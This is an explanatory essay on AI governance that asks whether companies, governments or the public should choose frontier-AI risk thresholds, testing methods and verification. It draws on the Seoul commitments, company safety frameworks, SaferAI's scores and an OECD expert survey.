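# Who sets risk evaluations for frontier AI: the roles of companies, governments and the public

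## Why companies, governments and the public are each said to be needed

Frontier AI is the common name for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Only a few companies build such models, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them. Before they release a new one they test it for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone break into critical computer systems or acquire a biological weapon. Those tests are one part of a risk evaluation, which in the wide sense is the whole process of choosing which harms to examine, testing a model for them, estimating the risk and judging whether it is acceptable. (International standards on risk management keep the phrase for the last step alone, the comparison of an estimate with a limit that someone fixed beforehand.)

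In late 2026 the companies still run most of this process. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe frontier companies as largely controlling what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Many researchers think this leaves too much to one party. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" and thought it unlikely to be enough, even though their group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted government intervention, safety standards developed jointly by several kinds of stakeholders, and outside experts to examine the models. Such proposals rest on the claim that companies, governments, independent evaluators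 and the public each bring something to a risk evaluation that the others lack. That claim is stronger for some parts of an evaluation than for others.

### Four choices

No set of tests covers everything a general-purpose model might do, so somebody must judge which harms matter most. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) concludes from this that evaluation is "never value-neutral". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies concentrate on a similar short list of harms, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons near the top. Violations of fundamental rights are harder to express as something a model can or cannot do, so lists of dangerous abilities tend to leave them out.

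The next step is to choose the tests. A model evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, an experiment with human users, or red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Testers' access to the model matters as much as their method. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks.

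Somebody must then say how much risk is acceptable. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a risk threshold is a limit stated in those terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

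AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which further safeguards become necessary. Ability is easier to test for than risk, but it is only a proxy, since the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. A compute threshold, which is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an even less direct proxy. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, because direct estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for that decision.

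A red line is a limit that no benefit can justify crossing. A regulator can include one in a set of risk thresholds by reserving the top tier for risks that are unacceptable under any circumstances. Some companies' policies come close to a red line by unconditionally barring the release of models that reach a capability threshold.

The last choice is who verifies the result. A company can check its own work, hire a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests its models or checks its safety claims), or submit to a public inspector. The options differ in who pays, who sees the evidence and who may publish.

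### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help people carry out some serious kind of attack. Let N be the number of attempts per year, p1 the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, and p0 the chance that it succeeds without the model. Then:

Added incidents per year = N × (p1 − p0)

The numbers in this example are invented. If people make 1,000 attempts a year and the model raises the chance of success by 0.00005 (one extra success in 20,000 attempts), it adds 0.05 attacks per year, or one every twenty years on average. The model passes if the limit, T, is 0.1 added incidents per year.

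| Attempts per year (N) | p1 − p0 | Added incidents per year | Limit (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Passes |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Fails |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Fails |

The model is the same in every row. It fails if there are ten times as many attackers or if society will tolerate only a tenth of the risk, and no test of the model itself could show how many attackers there are or how much risk society will tolerate.

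Different people have the information needed to estimate these numbers. The developer can help measure p1 − p0, because it has the model before anyone else and knows how to get the best performance out of it. But nobody could measure a difference this small directly, because a trial would need about 20,000 attempts before testers could expect one extra success. Researchers instead have to break an attack into steps, estimate how much the model helps with each, and combine the estimates. p0 depends almost entirely on things other than the model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Assessing Large Language Models*, by Saffron Huang, illustrates this with biological weapons. Besides asking whether a model will provide the information, Huang asks how likely people are to try, how the model compares with a search engine, and whether laboratories would turn away a suspicious caller who asks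 for chemicals.

Governments may know most about N, the number of attempts, through their police and intelligence services, though a developer sees some attempts on its own platform. The model may also raise N by leading more people to try. The formula would then understate the harm, because it uses the same N with and without the model.

The risk threshold T is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues name three trade-offs that anyone setting such a threshold has to make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. The threshold should also depend on the severity of the harm, since a limit that seems reasonable for attacks that kill ten people would be far too loose for attacks that kill ten thousand.

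The formula does not divide neatly into facts for experts and one value for everybody else, because the choice of baseline, p0, looks technical but also determines how much risk the world ends up accepting. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers measure added risk against quite different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the invented company uses its previous model as the baseline and releases three models in a row, each adding 0.05 incidents per year to the one before, every release passes the limit of 0.1, yet the total increase is 0.15.

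### Analysis and deliberation

People who assess the risks of chemicals, reactors and waste sites faced this mix of facts and values decades ago. The standard treatment is *Understanding Risk*, which the US National Research Council published in 1996 to advise federal agencies and others. Its committee distinguished two ways of understanding a risk. Analysis answers questions of fact using rigorous, replicable methods, under rules accepted by an expert community. Deliberation is any process in which people raise issues and consider them together by exchanging views, weighing evidence, negotiating and trying to persuade one another. The committee included scientists' peer review as an example of deliberation.

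The committee objected to the habit it called "decide, announce, defend", in which outsiders comment only after specialists and officials have done most of the work. By then the specialists may have answered the wrong question. For the proposed radioactive waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, they characterised the effects on health. Many Nevadans also cared about the economy of the surrounding area, and thought it unfair to send the nation's nuclear waste to a state with no nuclear power plants. More precise health estimates would not have addressed either concern. The committee said that a good process "gets the science right" and also "gets the right science". Throughout such a process, deliberation frames the analysis and the analysis informs further deliberation. The National Academies therefore wanted agencies to presume that interested and affected parties would take part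 at every step, and said that anyone who wished to restrict participation should have to justify it.

For AI, the nearest counterpart is the work of Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In a 2023 paper, they argue that a threshold for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from an adequate institution or process, such as an expert group, a democratic body, or fair deliberation that centres on the people the system may affect. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues drew lessons from testing the company's Gemini models. They added that industry, civil society and governments need to agree more closely on which risks these systems pose, so that evaluators can standardise what they test for. These ideas resemble those in *Understanding Risk*, but may not have been influenced by it. In the invented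 example, analysis estimates N, p1 and p0, while deliberation settles what counts as an incident, which baseline to use and where to set T.

### Three arguments for sharing the choices

One argument for including many people in deliberation about risk is that knowledge about risk is dispersed. The Collective Intelligence Project compares the evaluators of a language model to the blind men in the parable, each of whom touches one part of an elephant and tries to describe the whole. People can use a language model for anything they can describe in words, and millions of users will find uses that a small team of testers never thought to try.

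*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* divides the work of evaluation among three groups. Developers are primarily responsible for testing a model's capabilities because they know the most about it. Companies that build applications on a model are best placed to study how people interact with it, since they may have data on customer behaviour. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study the effects on society at large because they have specialist knowledge of fields such as finance and public health, and public bodies also have a duty to keep people safe and a reason to consider long-term effects. A workshop held by two non-profit groups in October 2024, which the Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* summarises, likewise concluded that each kind of organisation in the supply chain needs its own role in evaluation.

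Members of the public have more local knowledge. The National Academies say, for example, that an agency should almost certainly consult farm-workers before it regulates a pesticide, because they know best how people apply it in the field and so how much of it reaches them. The equivalent for AI would be teachers, patients or call-centre staff who see what a model does in their own surroundings.

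If knowledge were the only criterion, the developer would often be the best choice to write the tests, but developers also have conflicts of interest. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, treat this tension as a central difficulty in deciding who should write them. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable after seeing the results. Fixing T in advance reduces that incentive, but Koessler and colleagues warn that it creates an incentive to produce a low estimate. In the invented example, a company would pass instead of fail if it reported 0.00005 when the true difference was 0.00015.

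Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, but at present they are only partly independent of the companies they assess. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators typically work under confidential contracts and depend on a company's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

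Another reason for separating testing from development is technical. If developers can see a test, they tend to train towards it, and a good score then proves little. Google DeepMind deals with this partly in-house, through what Weidinger and colleagues call "arm's-length" tests, which use prompts that the development team never sees. This helps prevent training towards the test but does less about the conflict of interest, since the same company employs both teams and decides on release.

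Governments, like companies, have interests of their own. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the logic of an AI arms race has displaced older ways of setting risk limits, leading to faster adoption with lower safety standards. A government that wants its country to win such a race is poorly placed to be the sole judge of risk. Regulators also have smaller temptations, such as putting off an awkward decision.

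The remaining argument is that people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it, even if the developer knows everything and tells the truth. Those who might die in an attack did not agree to the model's release, and few of them will share in the profits. The National Academies say that citizens' groups, industry and others besides the official decision-maker have a right to participate in risk decisions. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and ask for a discussion of what level of risk society is willing to accept. Aviation offers a precedent, since the Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

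Little of this appears in AI companies' own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider zero on whether it had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

It is less clear whether a regulator's involvement is enough to satisfy the claim, because a national regulator answers to one electorate, while a model that anyone can use over the internet exposes people in many countries to risk. Testing also underrepresents people far from the companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a mapping of evaluations of AI's social impact that found too few evaluators from the Global South.

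### Input, decision and verification

A party can take part in a risk evaluation in at least three ways. It can give input (views or facts), share in the decision, or verify whether others carried out what they decided. An intelligence agency that estimates N gives input, a parliament that sets T decides, and an auditor who repeats the developer's tests verifies.

Dispersed knowledge is by itself a reason only to seek input from others, not to share the decision with them. One organisation could ask the intelligence agency for N, hire biologists to estimate p0 and poll the public about T, and still decide alone.

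A defender of shared decisions has two answers. The first is that whoever frames the question also decides which knowledge is relevant, as at Yucca Mountain, so a company that has left a harm off its list will not think to ask the people who know about it. This is a good reason to give outsiders a real part in choosing the harms, but it does not show that they should decide on the release. The second answer is that people may stop contributing if their input changes nothing. The California Comparative Risk Project, which the National Academies describe, was a long, expensive and widely participatory effort to rank the state's environmental priorities, and the governor rejected its approach almost at once. Its participants had given input but had no power to decide, and they would probably have been harder to recruit again. However, this is a point about how people behave, and an organisation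 with a good record of listening might avoid the problem.

Conflicts of interest are a reason to take verification away from the developer and to set the limit before the results arrive, but not to involve many parties. A single regulator with enough money, skilled staff and no stake in the outcome would be enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board analyses aircraft accidents mainly through experts from the affected organisations, without formal input from the public. The National Academies found in 1996 that people widely accepted the board's work, but thought that one or two controversial or embarrassing decisions could quickly undo that acceptance.

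Only the claim of those who bear the risk leads directly to a share in decisions, mainly those about which harms to list and what level to set for T. It does not justify having lay people design laboratory tests. An elected government could satisfy much of this claim on its citizens' behalf, provided it makes the decisions itself and does not leave them to the company by default.

The three roles can also interfere with one another. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent verification. Verifiers would apply those criteria but have no power to decide which risks need regulation. A verifier that also chose the risks would be making decisions that nobody had chosen it to make.

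American states began to write verification into law in 2026, but their requirements differ greatly. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year. California created an official designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to use them, so a designated organisation may have no access to any model.

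### Speed, secrecy and expertise

The most common objection to wider participation is that it is slow. Developers update their models often, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The National Academies conceded that broad deliberation takes time and money, and that parties who gain from delay may ask for more deliberation as a tactic.

Their reply was that people need not deliberate over each case separately. They can agree on a procedure once, apply it to many routine decisions, and review it from time to time. In the invented example, the limit and the baseline could stand for a year or more while evaluators estimate p1 − p0 for each new model. Haste also carries risks, since parties who feel shut out may go to court. The public does not seem to insist on speed either. A Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite found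 that 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards, even if these slowed AI development. The reply works less well when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody had put on the list. Someone then has to act within days, and the other parties can only review the decision afterwards.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. A detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon might help an attacker, intelligence agencies will not publish their estimate of N, and developers have designs to protect. But some of the four choices require less secrecy than others. People can debate which harms to test for, and how many added incidents to tolerate, without seeing any dangerous outputs.

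There are intermediate arrangements for the tests themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a proposal by Merlin Stein and others that public auditors with security clearances should carry out the evaluations that concern critical risks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the general question by examining nine evaluation regimes in other industries. Engineers have also proposed secure computing environments that let an assessor examine a model without being able to copy it. The drawback of such arrangements is that everyone else has to trust the auditor's findings, which makes the auditor's independence important.

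Most people lack the expertise to judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work. But the National Academies said that citizens "may lack technical expertise, yet have essential information", as the farm-workers do, and that agencies should pay for technical help where a group needs it. Technical expertise is also not enough to set T, because a virologist has no special authority on how much danger other people should live with.

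A group can rely on the expertise of someone it trusts. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the plant's operator wanted to vent radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor building, but the neighbours did not believe assurances that the risk was minor. Pennsylvania's governor consulted two environmental organisations that represented the opponents, and approved the venting once the organisations were satisfied that they understood the risk and could accept it.

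One successful case is weak evidence, and the 1996 committee admitted that little was known systematically about what works in public participation. Skills are also scarce well beyond the public. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations have the specialists and computing power to run a rigorous outside evaluation. A government or a citizens' group may win a formal right to check a model and then find that the only people able to check it already depend on the developer for access.

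## Company safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul commitments

The companies that build frontier models largely write their own rules for evaluating them. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which set out how a company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023. Most of the others followed the Seoul commitments, which two governments obtained from the industry in May 2024.

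### The promise made in Seoul

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

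Each company committed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk or in several other ways, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. Each company also committed to monitor how close its models came to the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. It would publish a framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

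The commitments are weaker on the role of outsiders. Companies should define their thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but the text doesn't define who counts as trusted. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the British government, which helped broker the commitments, has no guaranteed say in the thresholds of the nine American signatories. When companies assess a model, they should also consider the results of independent evaluators and governments, as appropriate. The public is mentioned only in the last paragraph, where companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and checking the framework, so a company can comply by stating that it involves none of them.

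According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's abilities could pose severe risks. The companies wrote their own thresholds without shared ones in place. They had agreed to align theirs with relevant international agreements, so shared thresholds would have bound them at least morally.

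SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had published a framework. Two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had committed to publishing a framework but had not published one. The Seoul text sets no penalty for failing to publish.

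### From a threat to a safeguard

Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026. The new version, 3.1, is an example of how a company reaches a decision about a threat such as a biological weapon.

Staff begin with threat modelling, in which they work out how an attacker might use a model to cause a catastrophe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, staff can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute to it, or start with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. Good threat modelling usually does both. The result is a pathway that specifies the kind of attacker, the tasks involved and the abilities that would make those tasks easier.

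The company derives a capability threshold from the pathway. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version defined the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by "uplift in reference scenarios", meaning the extra help an attacker would get from the model in standard scenarios. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind has since added lower Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt it to assess and reduce a risk that has become significant but is not yet critical.

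Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations", which should reveal when a model is approaching a critical level. Staff combine the results with a wider assessment of the model's capabilities and risks, and then decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

The safeguards are security measures, which stop people from stealing the model, and deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, which stop people from misusing a released model. Since April 2026, the company has applied a security standard it calls Security Level 2+ to misuse risks. The standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to a level defined by the research organisation RAND. To show that the measures are sufficient, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the September 2025 version,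 an "appropriate governance function" inside the company reviews the safety case.

Outsiders may take part in any of these stages, but only if the company invites them or the law requires it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". The company makes the crucial judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly distinguishes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff ran internal evaluations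 over a few days, consulted expert assessments, reached their conclusion one night and told the public the next day.

This is evidence that a framework can work quickly, and that a company will sometimes act on a threshold just because it cannot rule out that a model has reached it. Few public bodies could have gathered the same evidence in a few days. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. The experts gave input, and the public learned of the conclusion after OpenAI reached it.

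### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

A precise capability threshold can still be set too high, so that safeguards arrive too late, or too low, so that the company withholds a useful model for little gain in safety. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first set the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given severity. It would then use a risk model to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit, and set the capability threshold there. (In the invented example of section 1, with 1,000 attempts a year and a limit of 0.1 added incidents, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.0001.) Direct estimates of risk would carry more weight in release decisions if they became more reliable.

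The aviation and nuclear limits in section 1 each combine a harm with a frequency, which a capability threshold does not. When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Operators can argue about what is practicable, but they cannot change either limit.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, yet they recommend that companies define them now, which leaves the decision for the time being to actors they consider less legitimate. The best defence of this advice is that companies already make the decision. As SaferAI points out, a company without an explicit risk tolerance still defines acceptable risk through its choice of safeguards, in a way that outsiders can hardly examine. If the company published its tolerance as a number, a regulator could at least examine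 it and reject it.

The industry argues that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. There is little historical data on frontier AI, which may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise.

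This is a good argument against basing release decisions on risk estimates alone, and Koessler and colleagues accept it, but it has less force against stating a limit. People can say what chance of a thousand deaths they would tolerate before anyone can measure that chance, and engineers would then know how precise their estimates need to be. A number nobody can check could give false reassurance, though the danger is smaller if the company presents it as a goal rather than a finding.

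### How twelve frameworks compare

In a study first released in December 2025, SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, zero means that the framework does not mention the practice, and 100 per cent means that it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the industry's best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so some of the low scores reflect companies' choices rather than the limits of current knowledge.

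The table gives the overall scores and two others relevant to who decides. The first is for setting a risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is willing to accept. The second, from the study's appendix, is for consulting the public or regulators about that tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
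| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's score, the only one above zero in the last column, is generous. The company earned it for drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums", neither of which is consultation with a regulator or the public. To score well, a company would have needed a structured process for seeking public input and conditions under which it had to consult a regulator. Consultation accounts for less than one percentage point of the total under the study's weights, so Anthropic could come first despite scoring zero on it.

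No company scored as much as 25 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, chiefly because none combined a severity with a probability. xAI specified a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither figure shows whether the company would accept a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of such harm. The two levels of severity are also far apart. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. OpenAI's definition is roughly in line with this, while xAI's figure for deaths is a tenth of the register's.

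The frameworks are also weak at identifying harms that nobody has listed yet. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release. OpenAI did better in an earlier test version of its framework, which included plans for a workstream dedicated to finding new categories of risk. Outsiders' local knowledge could be especially useful for finding such risks.

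SaferAI acknowledges that its ratings have limits. Its researchers read only the published frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document that reports a model's capabilities and test results), although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Without independent audits, which have begun at some companies, outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a detailed framework is more careful than one with a sparse framework. The scores also reflect only whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is.

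There are further reasons for caution about the ranking. Three of the study's authors helped to write the proposal that its criteria come from, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI gave it 21. The finding on consultation is more reliable than the ranking because it depends less on fine judgements. Companies may well discuss acceptable risk with officials in private, but they promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part, so their failure to do so is a shortcoming.

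### Revisions

The Seoul signatories also promised to tell the public about any changes to their approach and give reasons. SaferAI was able to check this for two companies that revised their frameworks during the study.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was vaguer than the previous version in several places. The earlier version tied one threshold to a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new one referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions with a general reference to a governance function, and it let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. xAI's August 2025 revision dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and changed many instances of "would" to "may". SaferAI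 found no clear justification for these changes, though it acknowledged that the companies might have learned that their original commitments were badly designed.

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published a long explanation. The study covers the version of May 2025, so Anthropic's 34 per cent applies to a policy it has since replaced. The Seoul commitments require a company to explain such a change publicly, as Anthropic did, but not to get anyone's consent. The change fits less well with another part of the text, in which the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. The text made no exception for a company whose competitors carry on.

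Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind's April 2026 changes introduced earlier triggers and a higher security standard, but they came too late for SaferAI to score.

### The companies' case

The companies have a serious case for keeping much of this in their own hands. They know their systems best, and SaferAI's scores support this. It gave OpenAI 90 per cent for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This is one of the hardest parts of a capability evaluation, and outsiders with limited access are at a disadvantage in doing it. The companies also have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has, and a rule that looks sensible today may be pointless after the next model. SaferAI accepts that flexible wording suits a framework meant to help a company learn, but objects that the same wording makes it hard for others to hold the company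 to account.

Company safety frameworks deal with harms that are severe, credible and either fast or irreversible, and that a model makes more likely than existing tools do. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these extreme risks are well suited to the methods of safety engineers because countries generally agree that they are dangerous, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks from AI.

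It doesn't take public consultation to establish that a biological attack would be bad, but two people who equally dread one may disagree about whether to accept a slightly higher chance of it in return for faster medical research. Companies also differ on which extreme harms their frameworks should cover. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework, while OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its own.

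Competition gives the companies another reason to resist fixed limits. A company that keeps to a fixed standard when its rivals do not may fall behind them without making anyone much safer. Under the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk "would be small". It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. The Forum recognises the drawback that small increases in risk add up, as they did over the invented company's three releases, and calls this "risk creep".

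Companies can reduce this problem by coordinating, and the Forum exists partly for that purpose. It helps its members share information about threats, and it has described a common structure for their thresholds. One type of threshold identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm, and another determines whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to proceed. By mid-2025 all its members covered at least two of three areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. These similarities make their evaluations easier to compare. Coordination does less about the conflict of interest, because the companies negotiating a shared baseline would still gain by releasing models.

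The Forum does not claim that its members alone should decide how much risk is acceptable. In its February 2025 paper, it wanted a "multilateral discussion" of risk thresholds among stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle, a phrase that covers developers, deployers and regulators more obviously than ordinary citizens. In its later report, it went further and said that determining acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits "requires inclusive public discourse". Its critics agree, but the companies' frameworks contain no procedure for holding such a discussion or acting on its outcome.

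### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. State enforcement gives a public authority a power of verification that no government obtained in Seoul, but each company still chooses its own risk tolerance.

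How much the law achieves depends on the wording that companies choose. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic committed to repeating its evaluations at fixed intervals, and an official can check whether a company has kept a promise like that. It is much harder to show that a company has violated a statement that it "may" notify the police of a threat, which is the wording in xAI's August 2025 framework. In the February version, xAI had committed to notifying them immediately. SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

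The law may therefore give companies a reason to promise less, since detailed commitments are easier to break than vague ones and breaking them can lead to fines. Lawmakers could counter this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU does for companies that sign its code of practice. Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and SaferAI scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If courts treat only the compliance document as the company's framework under the law, promises made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy will remain voluntary.

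## Surveys on who should set risk thresholds

California's law, like the Seoul commitments, lets each company choose how much risk it will accept. In autumn 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked experts who should make that choice. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) published the answers in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Later surveys covered how much risk American security professionals would tolerate and whether the American public wants more regulation.

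### The OECD survey

The researchers invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 reached the end of the survey. Participants rated 98 statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and between 114 and 128 people answered those about who should do what.

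The table sorts these answers by the three roles from section 1.

| Role | Party | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Decision | Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Decision | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Decision | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Decision | Stakeholder panels | +1.08 |
| Input | Academic and research institutions | +1.43 |
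| Input | Civil society organisations | +1.28 |
| Input | Intergovernmental organisations | +1.19 |
| Input | AI companies | +1.12 |
| Input | People most affected by the risks | +1.04 |
| Input | The public | +0.66 |
| Verification | Accredited third parties | +1.28 |
| Verification | State bodies | +0.89 |
| Verification | AI companies | +0.79 |
| Verification | Auditors, accredited or not | +0.46 |

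Respondents disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds. They also disliked the idea of companies setting thresholds for now and governments taking over later. Koessler and colleagues, including Schuett, had recommended a similar approach earlier that year.

Respondents were close to neutral on average (mean −0.03) about an arrangement in which governments might set the outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds within them. This was not among the five statements on which respondents disagreed with one another most, which suggests that the average does not hide a sharp split. They gave much more support to panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people.

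Respondents seem to distrust companies mainly because of the conflicts of interest described in section 1. They agreed strongly that these conflicts can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and nearly as strongly that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). Only the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had more support (1.56) than the one on conflicts of interest.

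Private-sector respondents were less supportive of outside involvement than other respondents. They gave a mean score of 0.5 to the proposal that companies notify an independent public body, such as the EU's AI Office, if a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. They were also less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08 against 0.70), the method Koessler and colleagues propose.

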